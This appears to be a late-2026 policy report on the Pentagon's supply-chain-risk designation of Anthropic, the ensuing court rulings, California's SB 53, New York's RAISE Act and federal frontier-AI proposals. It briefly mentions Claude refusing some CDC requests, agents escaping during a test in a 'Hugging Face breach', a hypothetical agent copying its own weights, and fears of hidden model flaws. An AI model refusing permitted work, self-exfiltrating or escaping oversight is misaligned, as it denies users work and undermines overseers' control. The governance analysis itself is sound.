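The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, because Judge Rita Lin had both sides' emails and sworn statements. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it added an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Throughout, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. By January 2026, the terms allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis.

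In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

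Officials thought Anthropic was trying to overrule the military. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon and later became a vice chair of Trump's AI task force, wrote in a memo that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei told officials that the company had no objection.

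Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. A commander would understandably not want to call a supplier during a battle, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here." The formal notice reached Anthropic the same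 day.

### Two statutes, two designations

Hegseth sent two letters that relied on different statutes, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
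| Products covered | Those in the Pentagon's national-security systems, such as weapons and command networks | Most information technology that a federal agency buys |
| Who might tamper | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the company | None required beforehand | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency can postpone in an urgent case |
| Court | Federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days |
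| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency must also notify Congress, but neither statute requires it to test the product. The Pentagon's whole analysis of Anthropic was Michael's four-page memo, and nothing in the record showed which less intrusive measures officials had considered. Anthropic (2026) states in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the formal determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

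A contractor might use Claude to write radar software for the Pentagon and a booking system for an airline. Under these statutes, the Pentagon can make the contractor keep Claude out of the radar software. Hegseth's post would have made the contractor stop buying from Anthropic altogether, and Lin found that section 3252 did not authorize this. MeriTalk reported in April that the designation under section 4713 blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. The airline work could therefore continue.

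A company may find it easier to drop Claude than to prove that nobody on the radar team used it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). Some customers had already gone further than the law required. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

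### The California ruling

Lin ruled that Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation were unconstitutional retaliation for speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same regardless of the speech.

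The government argued that Anthropic's refusal to change its terms was reason enough to distrust the company. Lin thought the timing showed otherwise. The two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute had reached the press. Michael's memo also listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

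Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. Anthropic could have corrected a basic technical mistake by Michael, who had written that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic can't reach a copy of Claude once it is on the Pentagon's systems. To change the model, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it.

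In court the government stopped defending that claim and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. That is possible in principle, and ordinary tests could miss a flaw that appeared only in rare circumstances. The government's closest example was from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the record contained no sign of sabotage.

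Lin also counted the government's own behaviour against it, citing news reports that the NSA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, a month after the designation. The NSA's use of the model is good evidence that officials did not regard the company as a saboteur. It is weaker evidence that they trusted the model in weapons systems, since an agency could reasonably trust a model to search code for flaws but not to help run a missile system.

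Joel Thayer, who supported the government in the appeals case, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). That uncertainty is a sensible reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin said it was free to do.

### The appeals court's ruling

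A month later, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the section 4713 designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a national-security risk covered by the 2018 act (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also held that the defense secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology, and that Hegseth had acted constitutionally (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

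At a hearing in May, Katsas had worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They also suggested that an unpredictable model and a supplier the government didn't trust might together be enough to justify the designation.

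The statutes' wording helps explain why the two courts reached different results. Section 3252 concerns an adversary, a term that is hard to apply to an American company with a top-secret clearance. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, and a developer that trains a model to refuse certain orders has arguably manipulated how it operates.

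But the same sentence also mentions sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related objection that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The narrower reading is more convincing. Every developer influences its models through training, so the broader reading would probably let the Pentagon designate any developer it had some reason to distrust. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

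The majority's best argument is that judges are poorly placed to decide how much risk is acceptable. If a hidden flaw in a model could get soldiers killed, a defense secretary may have to act before anyone can prove that the flaw exists. In April, the same panel had refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent concerned the 2018 act's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Notice & Comment). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary, she argued in her dissent that Anthropic met the definition, but this is presumably an error, since that argument would support the majority.

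The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not revive Trump's government-wide ban or Hegseth's wider boycott, which Lin had struck down separately. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that they probably would, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Agreeing to rehear the case would normally set aside the September judgment until they decide.

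### Effects on safety research

There is little evidence that the designation interrupted safety research. The most suggestive evidence concerns the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has helped Anthropic test its models for nuclear weapons knowledge. After Trump's order in February, the agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. Lin's order doesn't describe the paused work, so it is unclear whether it included those tests. Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order on 26 March, which limited the disruption.

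Other government testing continued. American officials helped test Fable 5 before its release in June, and CAISI examined its safeguards again later that month. Independent researchers could keep their ordinary accounts, because the designation restricts what the Pentagon and its contractors use in defence work.

The designation could still make some future tests harder to arrange. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded laboratories to serve as outside assessors. Those laboratories do contract work for the Pentagon, so they might need an exemption to run Claude, even to test it for flaws.

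Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. The warning is plausible, since Anthropic's public criticism was one of the stated reasons for its designation. But it was a prediction, and it would be hard to find out which researchers had decided not to speak.

### Buying power as an oversight tool

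Procurement law doesn't require a supplier the Pentagon has excluded to test its model, report incidents or repair anything. The June export order ended with a stronger safeguard on Fable, but the designation gave Anthropic no comparable way to satisfy the government. Lin concluded from the government's court filings that even accepting the Pentagon's terms in February would not have been enough, because officials said they feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models anyway.

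An ordinary contract would address that fear better. The Pentagon could require any AI supplier to let Pentagon testers inspect a model's internal states and fine-tune the model. It could also require prompt incident reports and withhold payment until the supplier fixed a flaw. A supplier that found these terms too intrusive could decline the contract without being labeled a threat to the country.

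The government can also use its purchasing power to weaken a developer's safety limits. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under Thomas's proposal for an AI regulator, agencies would instead refuse to buy from developers that fell below agreed safety standards. Either policy would influence developers only to the extent that they needed the government's business.

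A designation can put much more pressure on a company than losing a contract, because it also affects the company's other customers. The 2025 agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic. The company told Lin that all the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and even $2 billion would be about 20 times the agreement's maximum yearly value. Lin's ruling removed the broadest of those measures.

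The court filings in Anthropic's lawsuit made public Michael's memo, parts of his emails with Amodei, and the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than its competitors. The Pentagon might be able to keep such details private in another case, because Section 3252 lets it restrict disclosure of a designation and, when it does, bars some challenges in court. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around that bar, but a developer that preferred to settle quietly might never test it.

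## State AI safety laws and proposals in Congress: categories written for frontier AI

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under purchasing laws that Congress had written to guard against saboteurs. Legislators in California and New York have instead written laws specifically for frontier AI, so they could define the category and choose its oversight tools at the same time. They mostly chose disclosure requirements, and neither law lets officials recall a model, license it or stop its release.

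California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the thinking behind SB 53. Governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials some ways to check it.

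### What the state laws require

Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. They place the heaviest duties on *large frontier developers*, which have trained such a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws are mainly about catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

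If the Californian company from the earlier example is a large frontier developer, it must publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its weights and decides whether to use a model internally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the other main duty, a transparency report that the company must publish by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses, the company's risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. Under SB 53, the company must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how it has assessed the risks from internal use.

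SB 53 lets a company choose its safeguards but requires it to follow the framework it publishes. If the company promised to test every frontier model for knowledge of biological weapons and skipped one, California's attorney general could sue. To win on its main claim against OpenAI, Florida has to show that OpenAI deceived consumers, while California would only have to show that a company broke its published promise.

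The company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. New York's shorter deadline wouldn't have helped with the Hugging Face breach, since its definition of an incident is about as narrow as California's.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, and New York can fine it up to $3 million for a repeat violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Multiple violations could bring multiple fines, but bad publicity would probably worry such a company more.

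### Whistleblower protection

Employees may know about dangers that their company has left out of its published reports. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on their reports.

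SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's servers and notices an agent copying its own weights would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, and the agent's behaviour might not be illegal. SB 53 also protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it would not protect an employee who sent the same evidence to an independent safety researcher.

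The RAISE Act has no equivalent section. New York employees would rely mainly on the state's general law, which covers substantial dangers to public health or safety as well as legal violations.

### What researchers can use

Researchers can use the documents these laws require to compare companies' frameworks and check whether a transparency report matches what a model does. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, though under SB 53 they must describe and justify what they remove. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state.

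Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries without company names. These may show whether a type of failure is becoming more common, but a researcher couldn't tell from them which model had failed.

Neither law gives researchers access to a model, whether through a helpful-only version, fine-tuning tools or an ordinary account. A company must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but can comply by reporting that it involved none. The laws also lack a safe harbour, so a company can suspend a researcher's account for testing the company's safeguards. SB 53 set up a planning process for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that might help researchers test models with published weights, but the legislature has to fund it.

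Developers can voluntarily offer more than the two state laws require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. If Anthropic dropped the plan, neither law would give those evaluators a right to stay.

### Does 10²⁶ still identify the frontier?

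The threshold works only if the most dangerous models take the most computing to train. Legislators have reason to doubt this. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A forum post, backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), relays a clarification that these figures include post-training, the later stages that teach a model to solve problems and follow instructions.

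These models may still fall under SB 53, because the law counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose the Californian company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and 2 × 10²⁵ to turn it into version 1. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. If the company then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to turn version 1 into version 2, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and version 2 is a frontier model. But if it builds version 2 from the original base model instead, the total is again 9 × 10²⁵.

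If Anthropic's figures include everything inherited from earlier models, most of its 2026 models are below the threshold. If the company counted only the new work on each release, some may be above it.

Anthropic would remain a large frontier developer as long as it had trained at least one model above the threshold. It would still have to publish a framework, but SB 53 would require the framework to cover only its frontier models. Anthropic could release a model below the threshold without a transparency report. If that model escaped and killed someone, the law would not require an incident report either. A developer that had never crossed the threshold would have none of these duties, however capable its models were.

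The gap will probably widen as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would need about 7 × 10²⁵ in 2027, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York officials have some power to make rules themselves.

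One alternative is to measure how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Researchers often express this as *perplexity*. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain of the next word fragment as someone choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on this measure. Such a limit could cover an efficiently trained model that a compute threshold misses. But Kaplan points out that the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models skills such as writing code.

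### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that laws cover companies based on their size, measured, for example, by total yearly spending on AI research or computing. A company above the limit would have duties covering all its frontier work, regardless of the model or how customers used it. The number of operations used to train each model would then matter much less. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper and now works at OpenAI.

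Their main evidence against compute thresholds is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It outperformed larger models in mathematics and programming because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, and it improved further when given more time to reason. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at programming and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

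Compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed training run that it had to restart, or the compute another model used to generate training data. They also imagine a covered model that produces a more efficient design for its successor, which might then need too little compute to be covered, although it exists only because of the larger model. If two states answered these questions differently, the same model could be covered in only one of them.

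A company-wide law could also cover dangers that aren't tied to a particular model, such as an insider who sabotages safety systems or steals the secret of a new training method. Under such a law, a regulator looking into the Hugging Face breach could examine how OpenAI supervised its tests without first proving that the escaped agents ran on a frontier model.

A spending trigger has weaknesses too. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, a start-up that spent $300 million improving a published model might produce something just as dangerous without reaching it. The threshold could also cover a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software and has never trained a frontier model. Companies might shift spending to affiliates or relabel it, and regulators would have to check their accounts as well as their models.

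An agency would still need to decide which releases to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties can depend on a model's properties, as long as they are part of a broader set of duties on the company. Using both company and model triggers seems better than using either alone. SB 53 already moves in that direction by reserving its heaviest duties for high-revenue companies, though they must also have trained a model above the compute threshold.

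### Three federal proposals

OpenAI, members of Congress and a policy paper that names no author have each proposed federal rules for frontier AI. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The policy paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), followed in November.

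| | Great American AI Act draft | OpenAI's blueprint | *A Safety and Security Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools borrowed from | State AI laws and financial auditing | State AI laws and government testing | Nuclear safety, biosafety, banking and weapons purchasing |
| Main examiner | Private auditors with a federal licence | CAISI, plus private auditors | Federal staff inside the company |
| State laws | Overrides laws on developing models, for three years | Overrides laws on frontier safety | Doesn't mention them |
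| Status in December 2026 | Discussion draft, apparently overtaken by newer bills | Company proposal | Policy paper |

#### Licensed auditors

The draft Great American AI Act would require frameworks and incident reports nationwide, similar to those in state laws, and add a new kind of external auditor. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and have another audit every six months. The auditor would assess whether safeguards were adequate, a harder test than the White House accord's, which covers only whether controls operate as intended.

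The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, but CAISI could revoke the licence of any auditor that wasn't independent. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* adds that auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. This immunity might persuade more organizations to become auditors, but it would also remove one reason to audit carefully. By contrast, investors can sue a financial auditor for a bad audit in some circumstances.

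Under the draft, auditors would report to CAISI, and state attorneys general could ask for copies. Independent researchers would have no right to read the reports or to test a model. The draft would give maintainers of critical open-source software access to developers' models so that they can find flaws in their own code, and legislators could write a similar right for safety researchers. The draft's whistleblower section would provide reinstatement and double back pay to employees and independent contractors who suffered retaliation, but only if they had reported a violation of federal AI law.

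#### Testing without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes eventually requiring CAISI to test the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Researchers would learn more from these publications than from the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. Developers could still share models with independent researchers before or during the government's review, but would not have to.

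If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely, but testing before release would depend on CAISI's budget. If the law allowed 30 days and CAISI's computers were busy for 35, the developer could release the model before testing began.

OpenAI wrote the blueprint before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and asked for incident reports only about "deployed models". A strict reading of that phrase could exclude an unreleased model that escapes during a test. In its follow-up, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledged that the breach and other incidents showed a need for stronger security standards across the industry.

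#### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months and specify the safeguards required at each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The idea comes from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

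Biosafety levels are a closer match for frontier AI than nuclear categories are. Officials can categorize a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds and how far an accident could spread. A model's hazard can change when someone gives it better tools or removes its safeguards, even if its weights stay the same. Experts choose a biosafety level by considering both the microbe and what the laboratory plans to do with it. Officials could likewise give one model different levels for public use and for internal tests with its safeguards removed.

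Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, and would have full access to facilities and models. Examiners who spend years with one company may become too sympathetic to it, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at a plant.

The paper doesn't explain what examiners could publish. The nuclear commission publishes most of its safety inspection reports, while bank regulators keep theirs confidential. Independent researchers could read what examiners found, apart from security details, if Congress copied the nuclear practice, but they would learn almost nothing if it copied the banking one.

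The paper would also require independent tests before the military used AI in high-risk missions, and penalties for contractors that knowingly hid serious risks.

### Would federal law replace the state laws?

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The draft Great American AI Act was narrower. For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, probably including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Families could still have sued over chatbots under ordinary liability law. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear whether the draft would have overridden a state law that governs a chatbot's behaviour but forces its developer to change how it trains the model.

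*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators considered another draft that would have overridden state AI laws while letting the government block unsafe models. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory independent audits and a national minimum that states could exceed.

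By December the leading bills had moved towards that position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious ones: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. It does not include the Great American AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan wrote the revised FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte had not formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the November paper proposes. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

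California may act sooner. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom called for giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns and limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.
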